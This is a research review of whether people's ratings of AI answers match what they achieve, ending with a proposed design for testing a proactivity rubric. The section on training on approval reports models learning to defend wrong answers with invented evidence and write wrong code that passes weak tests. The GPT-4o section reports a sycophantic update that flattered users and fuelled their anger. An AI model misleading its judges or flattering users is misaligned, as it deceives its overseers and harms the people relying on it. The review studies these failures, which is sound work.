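When rubric scores and votes disagree, collecting more of either can't show which is right. But if an answer is helpful because it leaves people better off, researchers can measure what people achieve with it. Some studies record both how people rate an AI system's help and how well they do with it.

### Expectations and the quality of the work

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use a chatbot to recreate a target image, write a persuasive message about a sales job and invent humorous acronyms. Each person used one of six models, three GPT and three Claude. Before starting, they read a page giving a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of participants read about the model they were about to use. The rest read about a stronger or weaker model from the same family,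 so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

Participants rated the model's usefulness, ease of use and intelligence before and after the tasks. GPT-5 scored their finished work from 1 to 5 with a rubric for each task.

The description affected ratings before anyone had used the model. On a seven-point scale of intelligence, people who expected a stronger model than they got gave it 5.46 on average, and those who expected a weaker one gave it 4.79. A smaller gap remained after people had used the model.

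Each step up in the real model's tier (bottom, middle or top) raised the work's quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. The description had no significant effect, but a modest one is possible, since a 95% interval calculated from the reported p-value runs from about −0.11 to 0.39.

The researchers then looked for what predicted changes in each person's ratings. In the table, 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none.

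| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is significant, but both concern changes in ratings. Someone who expected good work and got it had no reason to change their rating, so quality could be related to the final ratings even if it didn't predict the changes. Noise in the scoring could also hide a moderate relationship, since GPT-5's scores correlated with people's at only 0.30, about as well as people's scores correlated with one another's. The strong results for expectations are less surprising than they look, because they link two reports by one person about the same experience.

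Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to Chatbot Arena, but their participants did not choose between two answers, and Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. Hiding the names removes the cue the researchers manipulated, except where voters recognize a model from its style. The results apply more directly to ratings of a named product. For pairwise studies, the relevant finding is that after using a model, people can change their opinion of it for reasons unrelated to the quality of what they produced with it.

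### Advice with better ratings and similar effects

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of advice with a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a second group did so with another participant, and a third group had no advice.

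Participants who chatted with the AI rated the quality of its advice 0.89 standard deviations higher than other participants rated a person's advice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of AI advice would be higher than a random rating of human advice about 74% of the time. That resembles a 74% win rate, although each participant saw only one adviser and so never compared the two.

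Average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none. None of the differences was significant, though the study can't rule out differences of a few pounds.

Donations may have been so similar because the advisers suggested similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Two advisers who recommend the same donation will probably have similar effects, even if one gives better reasons. There is also no correct amount to donate, so similar donations don't show that the advice was equally good.

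The ratings are hard to interpret too. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, shared more facts and more often explained its recommendations. It also endorsed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Participants may have been rewarding any of these.

In this study, people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing, yet it didn't measurably change what they did. The study didn't collect pairwise preferences either, but a similar gap could arise with them.

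### Choosing a plan and then following one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) collected pairwise preferences from 126 people. They gave participants maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans that a language model had written for finding the answer. Participants picked the plan they expected to help them answer faster and more accurately, or called a tie. The software then chose one of the two plans at random for them to follow.

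This random choice let the researchers compare how people did with plans they had picked and plans they had rejected. Their speed and accuracy were about the same with both.

The researchers also worked out which plan in each pair was more helpful, based on everyone's speed and accuracy, adjusted for skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one on 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, counting ties as half. The rate over all 300 questions was about 54%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 59%, so preferences were at best a weak guide. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so some plans must have been wrongly labelled as more helpful. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a true match rate of 58% would appear as 54%.

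One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-point shots per game. One plan used totals for all 15 games. The other was to divide first to get 23 points per game, then subtract the 14 points from free throws and two-point shots, which leaves nine points, or three three-pointers. Most people preferred the plan with totals, but only 30% of those who followed it were right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan.

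Reading a plan closely wouldn't have revealed many of these problems. The researchers examined failed attempts with unhelpful plans and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

Participants tended to pick plans with fewer and shorter steps. This preference was sensible for trivia, where shorter plans also led to better results, but for maths, plan length had no clear relationship with success.

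### Programmers' choices and their productivity

A programmer who accepts an AI assistant's suggestion also expresses a preference, in this case for using the suggestion over writing the code without it. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers accepted more help from the models that saved them more time. The 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete coding tasks. Some had no AI, and others had a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool that suggests code as they type.

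| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies from which people copied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% |

GPT-3.5 did best on all three measures, so preferences matched the measured results for the best of these three models. But programmers accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from the other CodeLlama model, even though CodeLlama-34b saved more time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't track productivity, but three models are too few to establish this, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models wasn't significant.

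Speed may explain part of the mismatch in chat. CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Several participants complained about the delay, but it didn't significantly affect their performance.

Programmers' behavior after accepting a suggestion was more informative. They often accept code just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the productivity results.

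Satisfaction and measured results can also agree. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a company's deployment of GitHub Copilot, in which 72% of developers were satisfied and the median time saving was 20%. These figures don't show whether the satisfied developers were the ones who saved time.

Productivity is a construct, and a short test can miss parts of it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers for *Beyond the Commit* and identified six factors in productivity, some of them long-term. A count of tasks completed in 35 minutes doesn't show whether anyone can maintain the code a year later.

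### Unrequested suggestions during work

ProactBench's raters liked unrequested advice when they read it in someone else's conversation, but people who receive it while working also have to deal with the interruption.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a proactive coding assistant, which offers suggestions without being asked. Sixty-five students spent 20 minutes with a version of it and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. They completed 12% to 18% more with the proactive versions. But the ordinary assistant couldn't see their code, so some of this gain may have come from access to the code rather than from the unprompted suggestions.

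Comparing two proactive versions avoids that problem because both could see the code. One waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions and offered three at a time. The other, more persistent version waited five seconds and offered five. It still raised productivity over the ordinary assistant, but it halved the share of participants who preferred the proactive assistant to the ordinary one.

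These participants had used both assistants, so their dislike deserves some weight. The count of completed tasks did not measure annoyance, and a programmer who switches off an irritating assistant gets no benefit from it. A rubric that gave credit for every useful suggestion would score the persistent version too highly for the same reason.

Other evidence on coding suggests that timing matters. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers were three to ten times more likely to accept an autocomplete suggestion if they had requested it. They presumably made requests when they needed help, so the requested suggestions weren't necessarily better. Some participants said that frequent suggestions disrupted their train of thought.

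The effect on results isn't always detectable. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found no significant difference in completion time between versions of a programming assistant, some of which were proactive. Participants finished 50 of the 54 tasks, in about 17 minutes on average. With so few tasks, nearly all of them completed, the study could have detected only a large difference.

The replies that ProactBench tests are less disruptive than pop-up suggestions because they come when the user has just written to the chatbot. Extra advice in these replies takes time to read but doesn't interrupt another activity.

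### Questions whose benefit comes later

A clarifying question is another kind of initiative that raters can easily undervalue. It delays the answer, and a rater who sees only the current turn never learns whether the delay was worthwhile.

Suppose a traveller in a town with two stations asks for the last bus "to the station". Six of ten raters have the central station in mind and four the northern one. One reply gives the last bus to the central station, and another asks which station the traveller means. The six would probably choose the direct answer because it gives them what they want, so it would get 60% of the votes. But the question would have led all ten to the right bus after one more turn, compared with six for the direct answer.

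*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a way to count the later benefit of a clarifying question. Annotators answer the question, then judge whether the reply that follows fits what they meant. The method keeps the judgments of annotators who interpreted the request differently, so a reply that suits only the majority doesn't automatically win. If the question and the direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

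The same approach could apply to proactive advice. A rater who judged a packing list after trying to set up the projector would know whether the list included the right cable.

### Training on approval

Training models on human preferences can widen any gap between what people approve and what is correct. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Both models are now very old. The reward for the story answers came from models that imitate human judgments. The reward for the programs came from passing two simple tests, chosen to resemble the checks people make.

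People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a story and ten to check a program, and the researchers paid them more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Increase in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
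| Stories, trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved after training. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs more often passed the few tests people wrote for them and were harder to read. Motivated judges can therefore approve more answers without more of them being correct.

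A later attempt to reproduce the training casts doubt on how often this would happen in practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

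Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story experiment with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance for a choice between two options.

The rerun covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The rerun also suggests that approval and correctness can improve together when the judge has the information needed to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

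### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. The company believes all these changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it didn't publish an experiment that separates their effects.

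Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results, which it later called "the wrong call". None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. Users' preferences conflicted with these written criteria, and the company concluded that the criteria were right. A preference study would have counted the conflict as evidence against the criteria.

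User feedback after the release also helped reveal the problem, and OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days before deciding to act. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A flattering reply can be pleasant to read once but become tiresome or harmful over many conversations. OpenAI's account doesn't include measurements of what happened to users, so it is evidence about what the ratings missed but not about how much harm followed.

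### When choices and results agree

People's choices are a better guide to results when they can check an answer, have to deal with their own mistakes and see what happens next. A programmer deciding whether to keep a suggestion can run the code, has to fix any bugs and sees many errors within seconds. This may be why the suggestions that stayed in the program tracked productivity better than the ones programmers first accepted. The people who chose between plans had none of these advantages. They couldn't test a plan before picking it, and a bad pick had no consequences for them because the software assigned plans at random.

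People can use a system and still misjudge it if they can't tell how well they did. The participants who worked with the mislabelled chatbots could win a bonus for good work, but they rated the model without first receiving a score. They also couldn't easily check whether an acronym was funny enough to score well.

Preferences and results can also disagree because the results leave something out. The persistent coding assistant, for example, raised output but irritated its users. Their choices reflected that irritation, a real drawback that the task count didn't measure. If they had instead misjudged their own productivity, the task count would be more reliable than their choices.

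ProactBench's raters could check whether advice fitted the conversation, but they never learned whether it would have helped a user, for example whether a packing list would have saved someone a trip. Their preferences are therefore only weak evidence that the advice was useful.

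## Study designs that separate the construct from length and fluency

Harfi and colleagues plan a repeat study, which would show whether the 80% win rate holds elsewhere but not why raters chose as they did. To test whether choices track the RECOVERY rubric, a study needs some long, polished answers that aren't proactive and some proactive answers that aren't long.

### Five answers to each conversation

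A researcher could take ProactBench's 191 RECOVERY conversations and have one model write five answers to each:

- an ordinary answer, with no extra instructions
- a proactive answer, written after the model sees the RECOVERY rubric
- a recap of the same length, written to an irrelevant rubric that rewards restating the finished plan clearly
- a short proactive answer of a sentence or two
- a long recap, which exceeds the short proactive answer by about as much as the full proactive answer exceeds the ordinary one

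A recap makes a good control because the RECOVERY rubric fails any answer that only repeats finished work. Models also write recaps without being asked, and repetition accounted for 25% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's RECOVERY failures and 69% of GPT-5.5's. The irrelevant rubric should be as detailed as the real one and mention facts from the same conversation. Both prompts then signal that the answer will be graded, an effect that ProactBench couldn't separate from the effect of the rubric's content.

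In the hatchback conversation, the long proactive answer might be a packing list, and the equally long recap would go over the paperwork and schedule again. The short proactive answer might only advise loading the projector stand last.

The table shows the win rates that four explanations of ProactBench's 80% predict under the choice model from earlier. Each figure is the win rate of the answer named first.

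| What raters respond to | Proactive v ordinary | Recap v ordinary | Proactive v recap, same length | Short proactive v long recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactivity only | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Proactivity and length equally | 80% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Length only | 80% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Extra polish that any rubric prompts | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

ProactBench collected only the data in the first column, which is the same in every row. The third column is the main test of the rubric, and the last column shows whether length or general polish explains the rest.

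The columns can also be checked against one another, because in log-odds the first should equal the sum of the second and third. If recaps beat ordinary answers 75% of the time, for example, proactive answers should beat recaps 57% of the time. A large departure would mean that the effects aren't additive.

Raters may find recaps tedious, which would let proactive answers win too easily. A second control could therefore use generic tips of the same length. One of ProactBench's examples of a failed answer suggests checking the weather forecast and buying travel insurance, with no link to anything the user said. If raters liked such tips as much as advice based on the conversation, they would be rewarding any initiative, which is not what the rubric defines.

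### Scoring the answers and asking the questions

A model can see a rubric and still fail to satisfy it, so people should score all 955 answers against the RECOVERY rubric without knowing which prompt produced them. A separate group should score fluency. Language models could score the answers more cheaply, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that model judges may share biases with the models they rate, so the study should rely mainly on human ratings.

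One group of people should score the answers and another should choose between them. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose between two medical answers and also score both for accuracy and harmlessness. This let the researchers count how often a clinician chose the answer she scored as less safe. The count is worth copying, but someone who has just chosen an answer may adjust the scores to fit, which would hide some contradictions.

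Elhassan and colleagues found that surface features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than safety scores did. But their surface features included ratings of completeness, which in medicine is often a matter of substance. A researcher should decide which features count as surface features before collecting votes.

To avoid ProactBench's double-barrelled question, four groups of raters could each answer a different question about the pairs: which reply they would rather receive, which is more helpful, which is more proactive, or which is better written. Every group should be able to choose a tie. After choosing, the first group could also say whether either reply went too far. If one group has to answer all four questions, it should start with which reply it would rather receive, so that seeing the word "proactive" doesn't influence that choice.

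If a study asks raters separately which answer is more proactive and which they would rather receive, they could identify the proactive answers but still prefer the others. The rubric would then describe a real quality that these raters don't want.

The rubric scores should also favour each side in a good share of the pairs. *SyRuP* (2026), which presents a method for making models follow instructions, reports a blind test on 40 pairs of similar length in which annotators chose SyRuP's answer in 69.6% of decided comparisons. But the test used only pairs in which a model judge already favoured SyRuP, so the result can't distinguish annotators who agreed with the judge about each pair from annotators who liked SyRuP's general style.

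For proactivity, the researcher could sample several answers to each prompt and, after the blind scoring, pair ordinary answers that passed with rubric-conditioned answers that failed. Raters with a general preference for rubric-conditioned answers would then choose the lower-scoring answer. Agreement statistics such as kappa would also be more informative, because raters could agree in either direction.

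### The correlations to report

For each pair, the researcher subtracts one answer's rubric score from the other's and compares the difference with the share of votes. If the votes measure proactivity, and proactivity also drives the overall choice, the correlations should look like this:

| | Difference in proactivity score | Difference in fluency score | Difference in word count |
|---|---|---|---|
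| Votes on proactivity | highest in the row | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| Votes on writing | clearly lower | highest in the row | clearly lower |
| Votes on helpfulness | clearly above zero | may also be high | may also be high |
| Overall choice | highest in the row | lower | lower |

The votes on proactivity should also correlate more with the proactivity scores than with the votes on writing. Otherwise, a halo effect is likely.

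*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports part of such a table for a different quality, the use of analogies in explanations. Models explained 30 concepts in three ways: literally, with an analogy on request, and after Xu altered their internal activity to encourage analogies. Fifteen people scored the 90 explanations for analogy quality without knowing how the models had produced them. A model judge scored analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following.

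The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.663 with the judge's analogy scores, about twice as high as with its fluency or instruction-following scores. Xu concludes that people and the judge were measuring the same construct rather than surface quality. The correlations fit this conclusion, and few preference studies report a comparable comparison.

The design made the pattern easier to obtain, though, because the three kinds of explanation were supposed to differ in their use of analogy and differed less in fluency. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, the judge's average scores on a larger test set ranged from 2.74 to 4.38 for analogy but only from 3.96 to 4.66 for fluency. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The people also rated only analogy, using the judge's own rubric, so the correlations don't show whether analogies would influence people choosing freely between two explanations.

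Human and judge scores can correlate even when their values differ. People rated the literal explanations 1.32 out of 5 for analogy on average. On the larger test set, the judge gave literal explanations between 2.62 and 2.88, depending on the model, although its rubric reserves 1 for answers with no analogy.

### How many raters should score each answer

A low correlation may only mean that one of the measures is noisy. Generalizability theory estimates how much noise there is and how many raters it takes to reduce it. If every rater scores every answer, it divides each score into

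score = overall average + answer effect + rater effect + residual

The answer effect is how far the answer is above or below average, and the rater effect is how generous the rater is. The residual is everything else, including one rater's fondness for a particular answer. When n raters score each answer, the reliability of the average score is

G = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(residual)/n]

where V is the variance from each source. In Kishore's simulated human ratings, V(answers) was 0.871 and V(residual) was 0.391, so G is 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. If the votes had a reliability of 0.70, even a perfect match between votes and scores would then produce a correlation of only about 0.78, the square root of 0.87 × 0.70.

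The same calculation can show where a model judge's errors come from. In Kishore's simulation, asking one model the same question five times raised G only from 0.74 to 0.78. Spreading four requests across two models and two wordings of the rubric gave a G of 0.88.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the theory to real essay scores. With two writing tasks and two raters, G was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models. But G can be high even when all the raters share an error, as Kishore's hidden length bias showed.

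### Correcting for strict raters

The formula for G leaves out the rater effect because a generous rater raises every answer equally. With 955 answers, however, different people will score different ones, and an answer may look bad because it went to strict raters. Rasch models correct for this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the form

ln[P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

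Applied to proactivity, θ would be how proactive the answer is, δ how hard the criterion is to meet, and α how strict the rater is. τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching grade k rather than the grade below. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion has δ and τ of zero, and an answer has a θ of 1. An average rater, with an α of zero, will mark the criterion as met 73% of the time, and a rater with an α of 1 will do so 50% of the time. The model estimates raters' strictness from the answers that more than one of them scored, then removes it from the answers' scores.

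Researchers have used Rasch models with human raters for decades. Sachdeva and Boudol applied a hate-speech scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people to nine language models. On a question about violence, the models agreed well (alpha 0.758), but the thresholds between response categories were out of order, which suggests the categories weren't working as successive steps. The same check could show whether ProactBench's partial pass sits between a fail and a pass.

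The usual model assumes that a rater is equally strict throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that strictness may drift over a session or vary from one person's work to another's.

Combining several qualities in one model is a more serious problem here. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a single quality score to each summary and treats the rated dimensions as easier or harder to score well on. A study of proactivity and fluency needs a separate model for each, because a single score would assume that both ratings measure the same thing.

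### Putting comparisons on the rubric's scale

Pairwise votes rank the answers to one conversation but can't be compared across conversations. An answer that beats four empty farewells may be less proactive than one that loses to four excellent suggestions. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use yes-or-no criteria to put the results on a common scale. With its symbols simplified, their equation is

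P(answer meets a criterion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(s × b + h − d)))

Here b is the answer's Bradley-Terry strength within its own group, s stretches that group's strengths to fit the common scale, and h shifts them. The criterion's difficulty is d, and g is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad. The groups are comparable because the criteria are the same for all of them. If g and s are 1 and d is 0, an answer with a strength of 1 has a 73% chance of meeting the criterion when h is 0, and a 27% chance in a weaker group where h is −2.

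Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on search results. A language model made the comparisons and also answered five questions about each document, such as whether it was on topic or thorough. The researchers then compared the scores with grades from 46 people. Across search queries, the correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after. The test did not include human pairwise votes or chatbot replies.

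The method calibrates preferences but can't validate them. It never changes the order of answers within a group, and it requires s to be positive, so it can't represent raters who prefer answers that meet fewer criteria. A version that tests a rubric should let s take any value. A negative s would mean that raters preferred answers that scored lower on the rubric, and a value near zero would mean that their preferences were unrelated to the rubric scores. ProactBench would also need a common set of criteria, because it currently writes new ones for each conversation.

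### Sample size and cost

The study should be able to detect a modest preference between proactive answers and recaps of equal length. A 57% win rate is a sensible target, since that was the estimate for the lawyers' preference at equal length. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number of independent, non-tied comparisons as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

where δ is the distance from 50%, here 0.07. For a test at the usual 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size, z₂ is 0.84. The result is 7.85/0.0196, or about 400.

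Votes from one rater aren't independent. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, uses the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's votes. If ρ is 0.1, the requirements are:

| Comparisons per rater | Multiplier | Comparisons needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
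| 5 | 1.4 | 560 | 112 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,160 | 58 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1,960 | 49 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 4,360 | 44 |

The study needs more than 40 raters, however many comparisons each one makes, and may need many more. The individual win rates in ProactBench imply a ρ of roughly 0.4, or about 0.1 without the one contrary rater. At a ρ of 0.4, the study would need 172 raters making 20 comparisons each.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the size of the preference. A pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 57% from 50%, but it can show whether the instructions make sense.

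A result near 50% refutes the claim only if the study is large enough. With the equivalent of 400 independent votes, the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 45% to 55%, which excludes the target of 57%. With only 50, the interval would be too wide to exclude 57%. Lee warns against reading such a result as evidence that two options are equal.

Harfi and colleagues paid raters £10 for 20 comparisons, so 58 raters would cost £580. About 200 comparisons for each of the other three kinds of pair would be enough to detect a 67% win rate, and would bring the cost to about £900 per question, or £3,600 for all four. Having three people score each of the 955 answers for proactivity, at about four minutes per score and the same hourly rate, would add about £3,300. The total is roughly £7,000, excluding the fluency scores and the recruitment site's fees.

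Experts cost far more. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, so 1,160 comparisons would take 37 hours. Yang and colleagues valued time at $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large firms, so the comparisons would cost about $4,600 to $37,000.

### How matching length can distort the answers

A model told to write a certain number of words may pad a thin answer or cut something useful. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the length of summaries by adjusting the internal activity of Llama-2-13B, now a very old model. Shortening the summaries generally improved their ratings for conciseness and slightly lowered those for informativeness, while lengthening them did the opposite, so changing the length had also changed the content.

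Proactive answers have the same problem. A short answer has room for one suggestion, while a packing list may need ten lines to be useful. If a proactive answer is shortened and loses to a long recap, raters may be rewarding length, or the cut may have removed advice they would have valued. It is safer to generate many answers and pair those that happen to be similar in length, although such pairs may not be typical of what the model writes.

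People can also check the answers before anyone votes. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of translation, had two professional translators examine pairs of translations that differed in length, and kept a pair only if both independently judged the two versions equal in quality. This removed 92 of 1,851 pairs. Advice has no source text to check against, as a translation does, but for the proactivity study two people could at least confirm that each short answer keeps a usable suggestion and that no long recap contains one.
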